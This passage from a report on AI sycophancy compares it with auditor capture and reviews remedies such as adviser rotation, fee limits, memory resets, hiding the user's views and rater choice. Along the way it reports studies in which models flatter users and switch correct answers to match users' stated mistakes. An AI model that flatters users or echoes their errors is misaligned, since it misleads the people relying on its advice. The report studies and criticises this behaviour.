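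The choice of company can still make a real difference. On the moral questions in *Sycophantic Praise*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave unearned praise about 38% less often than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so a DeepSeek user with similar questions could gain a good deal by switching. That gain would come from choosing a less sycophantic model and would be available on the first day. A rule that made users change companies every year could just as easily move them to a more sycophantic model.

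The usefulness of a second opinion depends on how often each model fails and whether they fail on the same cases. Suppose model A praises 60 out of 100 bad plans and model B praises 50 of the same 100. The table gives the possible overlaps.

| How the failures overlap | Bad plans both models praise | Chance that B also praises a bad plan that A has praised |
|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 10 | 17% |
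| By chance alone | 30 | 50% |
| As much as possible | 50 | 83% |

In the last row, a user who consulted B after hearing praise from A would get a useful correction only one time in six. Such overlap is likely if the models' failures share a cause. For example, if raters at both companies preferred gentle answers for users who sounded upset, both models would tend to fail those users. But if only one company had corrected for that preference, its model could be a good check on the other, even if it had faults elsewhere.

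To measure the overlap, a tester can give both models the same plans with known faults, keep the ones that the first model wrongly praised, and count how many the second also praised. With 60 wrongly praised plans and a result near 50%, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way, so a trial this small could tell the first row of the table from the last but would be poor at finer distinctions. The tester should also include sound plans, because a second model that criticises everything would score very well on the faulty ones.

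It also matters who picks the second model. Regulators require auditors to rotate partly because clients choose their auditors and can dismiss them. A user who can change assistants may keep the one that agrees, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the flattering replies. An organisation that wants a genuine check should choose the second model before anyone has seen its answer.

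### When changing the adviser is worth it

Rotation is most promising when the conversation has drifted. A user can easily check for this by writing down the facts of the plan and the question in neutral terms, putting them to the same model in several new conversations with memory switched off, and comparing the verdicts with the one at the end of the long conversation. If the new verdicts are consistently more critical, something in the old conversation or the stored notes was probably pushing the model towards agreement. If they are just as favourable, another new conversation is unlikely to help, and the user would do better to try a model from another company, preferably one whose failures they have compared with the first model's.

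Rotation usually loses less knowledge with assistants than with auditors. Much of what an auditor learns about a client is hard to write down, whereas most of what an assistant knows about a plan is already written in the conversation. The EU requires outgoing auditors to prepare a hand-over file, and most of the Dutch respondents who wanted a better transition pointed to that file. One of them objected that a heavily regulated transition conflicts with the idea of a fresh perspective.

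The same tension arises when a user moves a project to a new conversation with a summary of the old one. The summary should include the costs, the sales so far and any advice from a lawyer, but not the earlier assistant's opinion that the idea was genius. If the earlier assistant writes the summary, the user should check it for that opinion, since a flattering account of the facts would carry the drift into the new conversation.

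## Fee limits and independence rules

Rotation replaces the adviser, but the client usually still chooses and pays the next one. Fee limits and independence rules instead address the adviser's financial dependence on the client. The strongest evidence that reducing dependence on clients can work comes from an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, in which factories could no longer choose or pay their auditors.

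### An experiment with 473 factories

From 1996, Gujarat required many polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the reports unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Presumably, many auditors therefore reported some readings they had not taken.

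The old system already had a form of rotation, since no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off auditors who filed false reports.

Duflo and colleagues randomly selected 233 of the 473 plants for a four-part reform that covered the 2009 and 2010 audits.

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
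3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these "backchecks" would happen but not where.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

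The clearest results are for airborne particulates at the end of the second year. Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of backcheck readings. The auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit, while the backchecks found 59%. Under the reform, 39% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of backcheck readings. The gap in the share of readings just below the limit shrank from 54 percentage points to 25, a large improvement, but a good deal of false reporting remained.

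Across all pollutants, the reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. The plants also polluted less, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems, readings under the reform were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. The reform therefore changed how the same firms reported and did not only attract honest ones.

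### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the fee. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. Plants could still have chosen a lenient auditor if the fee had been flat but auditors had not been randomly assigned. Even with random assignment and a good fee, a plant could have paid the auditor extra on the side if there had been no backchecks.

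The accuracy bonus started a year after the other changes, so there is some separate evidence about its effect. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, against a downward trend. The researchers did not randomise the bonus's timing, so something else could have changed then, but the jump is what a working bonus would produce.

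A second trial, which included some of the same plants, suggests that extra scrutiny is not always enough. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a companion report by the same researchers, describes sending recently retired officials to inspect some plants, which doubled inspections from two to four a year. The regulator cited these plants for more violations, but in the preliminary results their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that remain between an inspection and a penalty.

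For anyone adapting the Gujarat reforms to fix an AI model, it matters which parts were effective. Random assignment and central payment change the auditor's relationship with the client. Backchecks and the bonus are closer to changes in a training signal, because they affect which reports earn a reward, whoever the client is.

It is also unclear how much of the original problem was client capture. Duflo and colleagues point out that a reputation for leniency could win an auditor work from other plants as well as the current one. An auditor who under-reports for every plant to attract business depends on plants as a group, and may not be hurt much by losing any one of them. This could help explain why a three-year limit did not prevent the false reporting, since the next plant would have wanted the same favour.

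### What audit law limits

Audit law changes much less than the Gujarat reform did, since companies still choose and pay their auditors. The international fee provisions published by IFAC state that payment by the client might threaten independence, but that users of financial statements generally accept the practice. The law therefore limits the size and form of the payments.

The European Union's regulation, as adopted in 2014, has four main rules on fees and services for auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers:

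| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| No contingent fees | The fee for an audit cannot depend on its result |
| Limit on dependence | If one client provides more than 15% of a firm's total fees for three years in a row, the firm must discuss the threat with the client's audit committee, which considers a review by a second auditor. If this continues, the committee decides whether the firm may stay, for two more years at most |
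| Cap on other services | After three consecutive years of providing permitted non-audit services, a firm's fees for them cannot exceed 70% of its average audit fees from that client over those years |
| Banned services | The auditor cannot keep the client's books, run its payroll, take part in its management decisions or provide various tax, legal and valuation services |

Member states can set stricter limits. They can also relax the ban on some tax and valuation services if these have little or no effect on the accounts.

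The international code for accountants has similar rules, and ICAEW's *Fees charged to audit clients* describes the same 15% threshold. According to the *Summary of Prohibitions in the IESBA Code Applicable to Audits of PIEs* (2024) from IRBA, South Africa's audit regulator, a firm that stays above 15% must stop auditing the client after the fifth year unless there is a compelling public interest in its continuing. Firms also cannot judge or pay a lead audit partner based on the partner's success in selling other services to the client. Under IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code*, the sale of other services must not influence the audit fee.

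The 15% rule measures a client's fees against the firm's total income, so it can miss pressure on an individual partner. A firm that earns 10 million a year and receives 1.4 million from one client is under the threshold, even if that client is the lead partner's only one. David Duncan, who ran Enron's audit, was in a similar position. The rule about partners' pay comes closer to addressing this pressure.

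None of these limits goes as far as the Gujarat reform, which took away the client's power to choose the auditor and set the fee. The experiment is good evidence for removing that power and checking auditors' work, but it provides little evidence about whether a 15% threshold makes them more honest.

### Who receives the fee when the adviser is a model?

An AI model collects no fee, so a fee rule can affect it only through the decisions of people at its developer or at an operator that pays the developer for access. The table gives the nearest AI counterpart for each part of the Gujarat reform.

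| Part of the reform | Nearest counterpart for an AI assistant |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | Users cannot choose an assistant for being agreeable |
| Flat fee from a central pool | The developer earns the same whether or not users return |
| Unannounced backchecks | Independent experts judge a random sample of the questions again |
| Bonus for accuracy | Training rewards, or the pay of the developer's staff, depend on agreement with those experts |

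The first two fixes would change the developer's incentives but would not immediately change the assistant's answers. An audit firm in Gujarat could report accurately for one plant and falsely for another in the same month, because its staff knew which terms applied. But a model's weights stay the same when its developer starts earning money differently, so the new terms would affect the answers only once the developer retrained the model, changed its instructions or released a different one.

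The two cases also differ in who reads the advice. In Gujarat, the plant paid for the report and the regulator read it, and the regulator wanted the truth even when the plant did not. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a business plan is usually both the customer and the reader. If they enjoy the flattery, no one else in the transaction has a reason to complain, at least until the plan fails.

DeAngelo described how the fear of losing other clients helps keep an auditor honest. This restraint is weaker for an AI assistant, which may be able to flatter one user without losing others.

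### The case that developers are captured by their users

Several critics have argued, in effect, that users capture the developer rather than the model. On this view, the developer needs users to keep talking, so it builds a model that pleases them.

In December 2025, a group of US Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about sycophantic and delusional outputs. They asked the companies to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety" and to tie staff and leaders' performance measures to safety, "instead of just user growth or revenue". They also objected, among other design practices, to manipulating users to increase retention, and warned that the companies might be breaking state law.

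The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence made a similar claim in its *Preliminary Report* (July 2026). It wrote that chatbots developed sycophancy because people prefer agreement, which is the training explanation, and that sycophancy serves "to prolong interactions and create emotional attachment". The second claim gives sycophancy a purpose, and the panel cites no evidence for it in that sentence.

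Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) makes the most specific accusation, in its lawsuit over the woman who asked ChatGPT whether her lawyer was gaslighting her. Nippon alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users engaged so that it could collect their data and train its models on it, so the alleged motive is data as well as money. But Nippon makes the allegation "upon information and belief", which means without claiming direct knowledge, and cites no internal document or test result in that paragraph of the complaint. OpenAI said the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law*.

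For a developer's interest in engagement to cause flattery, several things have to happen:

1. The developer gains when users stay longer or return more often.
2. Its staff therefore measure return visits, approval or time spent.
3. Those measurements influence what the model learns or which version the company releases.
4. Agreeable answers score better on them than frank ones.

The first step is true of most companies that sell subscriptions. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up data is an example of the third, since the data measured approval. Cheng and colleagues' experiments are good evidence for the fourth, although they measured whether people said they would return, not whether they did. But none of this shows that OpenAI or anyone else wanted a flattering model. A team could add approval data because it hoped to make answers more useful, and get flattery as a side effect.

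The attorneys general give both explanations. Their definition of sycophancy includes exploiting "quirks in the human evaluators", and they warn that RLHF can make a model match users' beliefs rather than the truth. That could happen even at a charity with no customers, if its raters slightly preferred flattering answers.

Commercial pressure can also discourage flattery. A company that buys an assistant to review contracts will lose money if the assistant approves bad ones, and may cancel. How much a developer gains from flattery probably depends on whether its customers discover the assistant's mistakes soon enough to blame it.

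Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* attributes some of the uncertainty about causes to leading developers' limited transparency. Its suggested questions for companies include what they knew about sycophancy risks before releasing their latest models. The answer would be more useful than another argument about motives, especially if it included the usage figures managers saw when they approved a release.

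### Why a limit per client has nothing to limit

The obvious reply to the capture argument is that no single user has any power over the developer. The UN panel's report put OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2026 at $25 billion. A subscriber paying $240 a year would account for about one hundred-millionth of that. A customer would have to spend $3.75 billion a year to reach the 15% threshold in audit law.

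A limit on what a developer may earn from one subscriber would therefore not affect flattery. A limit of $100 a year would cut the developer's income, but the rest would still depend on pleasing the same users, and the developer might try to attract more users to make up the difference.

The reply is correct about per-client limits, but it doesn't refute the broader argument, because an industry can depend heavily on its customers without depending on any one of them. The Gujarat auditors may have depended on their clients in much the same way. But dependence on a whole market isn't client capture as this report defines it, and it calls for different rules. According to Nippon's own complaint, OpenAI develops and deploys model updates centrally and trains on aggregated data, so even on Nippon's account, each user's influence is combined with that of other users.

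Bans on other services also don't apply well to AI assistants if the aim is to reduce financial dependence, because an assistant has no separate consulting contract to protect. But the bans are a useful model for separating roles, since an auditor who kept a client's books would be checking their own work. A user creates a similar situation by asking an assistant to write a business plan and then assess it. The user can easily test whether this makes the assistant more generous by submitting the same plan in two new conversations, once as the assistant's own work and once as a stranger's, and comparing the verdicts over several trials.

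The ban on contingent fees has the closest parallel in AI training. An auditor's fee cannot depend on whether the client likes the opinion, whereas a model trained on user approval learns from whether users like its answers. Excluding user approval from the reward would be a sensible rule to consider, but it would work by changing the training signal, even if the idea came from auditing.

### What a rule for developers would have to change

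A rule that separates revenue from safety could leave the model unchanged. A company might move its safety team to another building and have it report to a different executive, but keep training and releasing models exactly as before. To reduce flattery, the rule has to change a decision that affects the model's answers.

**Launch decisions.** Suppose a developer has two versions of a model ready. Version A agrees unduly with 30% of users, and 62% of its users return the following week. Version B agrees unduly with 40%, and 64% return. A team judged on return visits will release B. If a safety team can block any version that agrees unduly with more than 35% of users, the company has to release A.

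This works only if a better version exists. If the two versions had rates of 38% and 40%, the safety team could delay the launch, but someone would still have to change the training. The attorneys general asked for safety tests before release, publication of the results and a procedure for recalling models with dangerous outputs. OpenAI's withdrawal of the April 2025 update was such a recall, and it worked quickly because the earlier model was still available.

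Users may return to an assistant because it is useful or because it flatters them, and the number of return visits alone cannot show which. A developer could copy the backchecks by taking a random sample of questions from consenting users, removing any hint of what they hoped to hear, and asking outside experts to judge the same cases. It would then give a bonus to the staff whose model came closest to the experts' judgments.

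The Gujarat formula averaged the differences between audit and backcheck readings, so errors in opposite directions could offset each other. An assistant that praised 200 bad plans and condemned 200 good ones would look unbiased by that measure, so a developer should count the two kinds of error separately. The developer should also keep the sampled questions secret from the people training the model, as the researchers in Gujarat kept the backcheck visits unannounced. Otherwise the staff could improve the score by training the model on those questions.

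**Training data.** Even if a company reformed its launches and metrics, its raters could go on preferring agreeable answers. The attorneys general asked companies to train the people who provide RLHF ratings, report publicly on datasets and areas in which models could show sycophancy, and publish the specific changes they make to training data after a problem comes to light. These requests affect the model most directly and have the least to do with revenue. They would make just as much sense for a developer that had no revenue.

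The letter asked the companies to commit to its full list by 16 January 2026. Some of companies' responses to criticism fall outside all three categories. For example, according to Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, OpenAI changed its usage policies in October 2025 to prohibit people from using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. The new policy restricts users, but it does not by itself change what the model writes when someone ignores the policy.

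Courts and regulators would face a similar difficulty. Nippon wants an order that stops OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. Stanford Law School points out that OpenAI could obey only by redesigning the system, and that a court would have to specify which outputs the system must refuse and how to measure compliance. An order to keep revenue out of safety decisions would need similar detail, such as a maximum rate of undue agreement on a named test.

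Stanford Law School also discusses a policy statement that the US Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026. Under the proposal, a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers a model towards goals the user didn't ask for and doesn't disclose it. The statement does not mention sycophancy or engagement, and Stanford Law School says that applying it to them is its own inference. Even if regulators accepted that inference, a developer might be able to comply by adding a notice to its terms of service, without removing the reward for agreement.

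### When one customer is large enough to matter

Fee limits make more sense for small developers and for operators. A start-up might earn $2 million a year from its model, $800,000 of it from one wellness app. If the app's managers believed that disagreement drives people away and asked for a gentler assistant, they could plausibly get their way over the objections of the start-up's safety staff, because the app provides 40% of its revenue. An operator would then have captured the developer in the ordinary sense, and the app's users would receive the flattery.

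If one customer provided more than 15% of the start-up's income, an audit-style rule could require the start-up to disclose the dependence and let an outside tester examine the version of the AI it makes for that customer. This is closer to the European rule than an outright ban on the income, which could put a small company out of business.

Another case is a shopping site that earns a commission each time its assistant recommends a purchase. The commission resembles a contingent fee, and banning it would remove a real incentive to give bad advice. But the incentive is to recommend buying, even to a user who hopes to hear that their old phone is good enough. An assistant that talks such users into a new phone has a sales bias, and a measure against sycophancy would be the wrong remedy.

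A tester can check whether a large customer is getting special treatment by sending the same questions through that customer's product and a smaller customer's, then repeating the comparison with identical instructions and the same version of the model. If a difference in the answers disappears the second time, it came from the instructions or the version, and the next step is to find out who asked for them and what they were paying.

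## Memory resets and hiding the user's views

One subscriber's fee is too small to matter to a large developer, so persistent memory is the closest most assistants come to having a tie with a particular user. A memory reset removes that tie, and the evidence from AI systems about its likely effect is much better than the evidence about rotation or fee limits. Hiding the user's views also removes cues from the current message.

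### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain and colleagues asked 38 students at American colleges to use a study chatbot for their ordinary queries for two weeks. The students averaged about 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged in the wrong. Each account ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?", and the researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

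Each model answered with no context, with a student's whole conversation history, and with a short memory profile that software condensed from that history. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with the whole history | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
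| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For the first three models, the profile had a much larger effect than the history it came from. If a long history with a user made the models more sycophantic, the full history should have had at least as large an effect, since it contained everything in the profile and more. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and the history did not. Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. A developer who finds a similar effect should try removing the instruction before deleting stored notes about users.

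The unrelated conversations mentioned earlier, which matched each student's history in length, raised the rate by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. For GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini, that is close to the effect of the students' real conversations, so most of what looks like familiarity in those two models may be an effect of long input. (Llama's figures are less reliable, because it produced gibberish with many of the long inputs and the researchers had to exclude them.)

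The students rated how accurately Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini had described their personalities, and these ratings had no significant association with undue agreement. With only 38 people, the study could have missed a modest effect.

When the models explained political topics, their explanations did match a student's politics more closely if they had inferred those politics accurately, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. This is harder to call a fault, since an explanation can suit the reader's outlook and still be correct.

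The profiles were written using a simple method, and commercial products may write better or worse ones. For GPT 5.1, a reset would not have reduced sycophancy, and 41% of replies would still have been sycophantic, the same rate as without any context.

### How a note can lose the correction

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a user has been wrong about something in an earlier conversation. Its benchmark, MIST, starts with questions that have an accepted answer, 398 on science and medicine and 200 on moral choices. For each question, a model invented a plausible mistake. Two models then acted out a short conversation in which a user held to the mistake while an assistant politely corrected it.

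The model under test later answered the original question. It had either no history, the full conversation, or notes that one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep) had made from it. The researchers counted how often an answer that had been right without any history switched to the one the user's mistake pointed to. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

| What the model saw | Moral questions | Science questions |
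|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| The full conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

The 1% in the top row is run-to-run variation. With Mem0, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the moral questions fell from 94.8% to 55.7%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. Other models did the same or worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0, and Kimi K2.5 went from 16.2% to 69.8%.

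Bensal and colleagues blame the way these systems extract notes. Suppose a user insists that the gag-gift plan cannot fail, and the assistant replies that most of the $30,000 would probably be lost. A system that extracts short facts from the user's messages might store "User is certain the gag-gift business will succeed" but not the reply. The next conversation then starts with the user's mistake but not the assistant's correction.

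Two further experiments support this explanation. When the simulated assistant firmly challenged the user instead of agreeing, sycophancy on the moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep's notes but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0's, as expected if Mem0 had stored little of what the assistant said. When the researchers replaced the notes with prose summaries of the whole conversation, sycophancy fell by about 43% on average, however short the summaries were, so what the notes omit seems to matter more than how much they omit.

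Wording also affects sycophancy. The full conversation produced more sycophancy when the researchers presented it to the model as stored memories (21.4%) than with a minimal prompt (12.6%). The heading "memories" may signal to a model that it should use what follows.

The science results are a reason not to generalise from the 41%. A chemistry question leaves little room for a user's opinion, but a model can read a moral question as asking what this particular user ought to do given their own values. The researchers used moral scenarios on which people largely agree, so the switched answers were still poor, but some may have come from a misplaced attempt to tailor the answer to the user.

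### Does the assistant need a stake in the user?

MIST also included users who were right. When the notes recorded a correct belief, GPT-5.2 changed many of its wrong answers to right ones. On the moral questions, it corrected about 87% of its wrong answers with notes from Mem0 or MemOS, and 72% with the plain conversation history. Those percentages are rough, because GPT-5.2 got only about ten moral questions wrong in the first place. On science, the figures were 38% to 43%.

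This suggests that the model follows the information about the user in its input, for better or worse, and does not need a stake in the user to do so. The result alone cannot rule out client capture, because a captured adviser would also agree with a client who was right.

The comparison between notes and full conversations is stronger evidence. The user, the mistaken view and the short acquaintance were the same in both cases, and only the record differed. GPT-5.2's rate on the moral questions was 5.7% with the full conversation and 41.2% with the notes. An assistant trying to please this user would have had as much reason to do so in either case. The users were also simulated, and Mem0's notes on a moral conversation came to about 47 tokens (a few dozen words), so there was little relationship that could have captured the assistant.

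None of these experiments varied how much the user was worth to the provider, so they do not test capture through money. But they account for a large relationship effect without it, so a reset can be worth trying even if the assistant is not captured.

### Agents that write their own notes

Some newer assistants decide what to remember. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in two such systems, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In one of its 1,600 tasks, a user says that throwing belongings away is never right and praises a method called Sentimental Archiving. In a new session, the user asks for a decluttering guide for clients without mentioning the method. The agent had noted the preference, and it wrote a guide telling the clients to catalogue everything they owned.

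In the later session, agents relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where they had saved it and 35.6% where they had not. The agents chose what to save, so the comparison was not randomised, but the gap was still 28 points between runs of the same task. Agents often strengthened a claim as they wrote it down. In 38.8% of runs they recorded it as a stable preference, a fact or a standing procedure, and in 25% the record no longer showed that the claim came from the user.

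Better training has made newer models fail much less often. In Hermes-Agent, the overall failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6-Sol. But across the newest model in each of four families, failures were still 2.4 times as common when the agent had saved the claim in its notes (40.8%) as when it had not (16.8%).

Deleting notes could not have prevented the 35.6%, since in those runs the later session contained nothing from the user's earlier claim.

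Mao and colleagues tried several remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. For later questions on the same subject in Hermes-Agent, the failure rates were as follows:

| Remedy after the agent had its chance to save the claim | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 36.3% |
| The user takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% |
| The user tells the agent to treat all its notes as unverified | 27.8% |

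Taking the claim back did little in the other study, but in MIST, sycophancy with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9% on the moral questions when the user accepted the assistant's correction. This is probably because the user in MIST accepted the correction before the memory system made its notes, so the notes could include the change of mind. In the other study, the agent had already written the claim down.

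Users who ask an agent to delete a note should check that it has done so. After two rounds of such requests, about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the files, even though the failure rate had fallen. Firmly telling the agent beforehand not to save the claim worked about as well as two rounds of editing.

### Full resets and better notes

A full reset removes everything the notes contribute, good and bad. Someone with a nut allergy has to mention it again, and an assistant that knew a user's last business had failed for lack of cash will no longer bring that up. Better notes are meant to keep such facts without the flattery. Bensal and colleagues tested three versions on GPT-5.2 with Mem0. For each version, they used a separate multiple-choice test to measure how well the model could recall facts from long conversations.

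| Change | Sycophancy on moral questions | Recall test | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 73.6% | Notes often drop the correction |
| Warn the model that memories may be opinions or misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% | Slightly worse recall |
| Include the assistant's messages when making notes | 20.3% | 75.2% | Notes can attribute the assistant's view to the user |
| Summarise the conversation instead | 12.8% | 75.7% | No way to update old summaries |
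| Full reset | About 1% | Nothing to recall | The user must supply every useful fact again |

Summaries achieved about 70% of the reduction that a reset would have, and recall was slightly better than before. They are the best of the three on these figures, but the test used short conversations. After a year of use, the summaries would contain plans the user had dropped and opinions they had since changed, and the tested version had no way to reconcile them.

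The second change was also crude. To make Mem0 store the assistant's side, the researchers relabelled the assistant's messages as the user's, so the notes tended to describe a user who believed both the mistake and its correction. A note such as "User expects the plan to succeed; assistant warned that the market is tiny" would be more accurate and just as easy to read.

Keeping the whole conversation doesn't fully solve the problem either. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on factual questions after conversations that contained a misleading belief or preference. The model answered 74.3% correctly with no memory, 61.7% with the full dialogue and between 56.3% and 63.4% with seven memory systems, so the full dialogue was about as harmful as the notes. A record can only protect the model if someone in it objected. In MIST, the full conversation led GPT-5.2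 astray on 15.5% of moral questions when the assistant had endorsed the user's mistake, compared with 5.3% when the assistant had challenged the user.

Accurate notes can mislead too. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding stored memories cut accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3% on test questions selected so that all the memories were correct and relevant. Every answer that went from right to wrong followed the memory. The percentages would fit a sample as small as 75 questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain. In the paper's example of how this happens, a note records that the user is a cardiologist. The note is a good reason to use technical language when explaining a guideline, but not to recommend the treatment the user prefers when the patient's test results favour another.

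Their own remedy leaves the memories alone and changes how the model uses them. Before answering, the model works out when each memory could mislead, decides what the memory may influence in the current task, and checks that the answer stays within those limits. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this cut the failure rate on one test of memory-induced sycophancy from 76.5–82% to 51–58.5%, depending on the memory system.

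With GPT-5.6-sol and one of the memory systems, it raised overall accuracy from 85.8% to 89.0%, but accuracy on tasks where the model should have used the memory fell from 79.7% to 70.7%. Xiang and colleagues saw a similar tradeoff when they told a model to use memory with caution. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy on average in every setting they tried.

For most people, the sensible compromise is to match memory to the task. Someone who wants a recipe or a continuation of last week's work can leave memory on. Someone who wants a verdict on a plan, a dispute or a treatment can turn it off for that conversation, where the product allows it, and paste in the relevant facts. A developer could automate this by withholding stored opinions when a user asks for a judgment, while still supplying facts such as allergies and budgets. Separating opinions from facts would take some care, since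 "User cannot afford to lose the $30,000" is a fact that should affect the verdict.

### Asking instead of telling

A memory reset does not remove opinions from the user's current message. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested how much the phrasing of those opinions matters in *Ask Don't Tell*. They wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, and turned each into ten statements of the same idea. Some were plain assertions, others began "I believe" or "I am convinced", and others attributed the belief to "the user".

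GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 440 prompts, and two grader models scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15. Questions drew almost no sycophancy, and statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Among statements, sycophancy rose with the user's certainty, from plain assertions to beliefs to convictions, and was higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes". The median score across all answers was 1, so much of the sycophancy was mild.

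The researchers then tried rewriting the statements before the model answered. Their statistical model gives each method's effect on the odds that an answer scores above any given level of sycophancy, which works out as follows:

| Method | Reduction in the odds |
|---|---|
| Another model turns the statement into a question and passes on only the question | 81% |
| The same model turns the statement into a question, then answers it | 62% |
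| The prompt tells the model to answer without being sycophantic | 46% |
| The same model changes "I believe" to "the user believes", then answers | 21% |

The last row comes from a separate experiment on first-person statements, where the plain instruction achieved about 50%. Third-person wording is therefore a weak fix on its own, since a prompt like "The user believes the plan is brilliant" still includes the opinion and attributes it to the user.

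The gap between the first two rows fits the idea that removing a cue works better than asking a model to ignore it. The answering model never saw the user's statement in the first method, but still had it in its input in the second. The study did not establish that this difference caused the gap, and using a second model may have helped in some other way.

Another method leaves the user's view in the prompt but has the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. In *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026), this reduced sycophancy to nearly zero across six models, and the models still responded to real evidence. Plain instructions not to be sycophantic reduced it moderately and sometimes backfired.

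A person can use either method without any software. They can ask "Would this gag gift sell?" instead of writing "I'm convinced this gag gift will sell", and then ask what the answer would be if they had called the gift a terrible idea.

These results come mostly from single messages written for the experiment, and Dubois and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten prompts led to more accurate answers. Real requests are also harder to neutralise, because ending a long account of the user's side with a question does not make it neutral. The accounts in Jain and colleagues' study all ended with a question, and the models still failed to suggest any fault in 30% to 73% of replies without context.

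Automatic rewriting can also lose important information. Suppose a user writes "I've stopped taking my medication and I feel wonderful," and the system turns this into "Is it a good idea to stop taking medication?" The question might get a more balanced answer, but it leaves out that the user has already stopped and may need help today. A safer design would let the model check the original message for urgent facts and use the rewritten question only for the verdict.

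### Hiding whose work it is

Blinding hides the plan owner's identity as well as their opinion. A reviewer who doesn't know whose plan it is has no particular person to please, which is why journals and examiners often conceal authors' names. The evidence that blinding would make an AI reviewer franker is indirect. The weak result for third-person wording doesn't fairly test blinding, because that wording still linked the belief to the user.

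To try hiding their views, the user can turn memory off and use the same neutral request that checks for drift in a long conversation, but also remove names, "my" and "our". Calling the plan a rival's would be a mistake, since it hints that the user would enjoy seeing it criticised. Leaving memory on would defeat the purpose if the notes mention a gag-gift business.

Even then, a model may guess that people usually submit their own work. A user can get around this by submitting several plans of the same kind and asking for a ranking, without indicating which one matters. Ranking also helps with general leniency, which blinding alone doesn't reduce, because a model that praises every plan must still put one last. However, the plan ranked first may still be bad.

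### Why hiding the cue works under either diagnosis

Rewording a prompt as a neutral question from an unnamed person helps whether the assistant is captured by the user or has learned in training to echo whatever opinion appears in the prompt. A captured assistant would shade its advice to keep the user happy, but it could not tell from a neutral question what the user hoped to hear. An assistant that echoes opinions would have none to repeat.

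This makes hiding the cue a good choice for someone who has to act before knowing the cause. It changes only the message and leaves the notes and the weights as they were, so it is neither a relationship measure nor a training-signal measure. For the same reason, its success is not evidence for either diagnosis. If a company hid the cue in its users' requests and then got frank answers, it could not conclude that the assistant had been attached to those users.

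The preference-sensitivity test shows how a user's stated preference affects a model's answer. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) uses a version in which the user always states a preference for the opposite of the model's usual position. If the model reverses its position, hiding the preference should help. If the model keeps a verdict that was already too generous when no preference was stated, hiding the preference won't help, and the remaining options are to use a different model or change the training.

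## Choosing whose judgments train the model

For a model that is too generous to everyone, one place to begin is with the raters whose choices train the preference model.

### Two reasons to reward agreement

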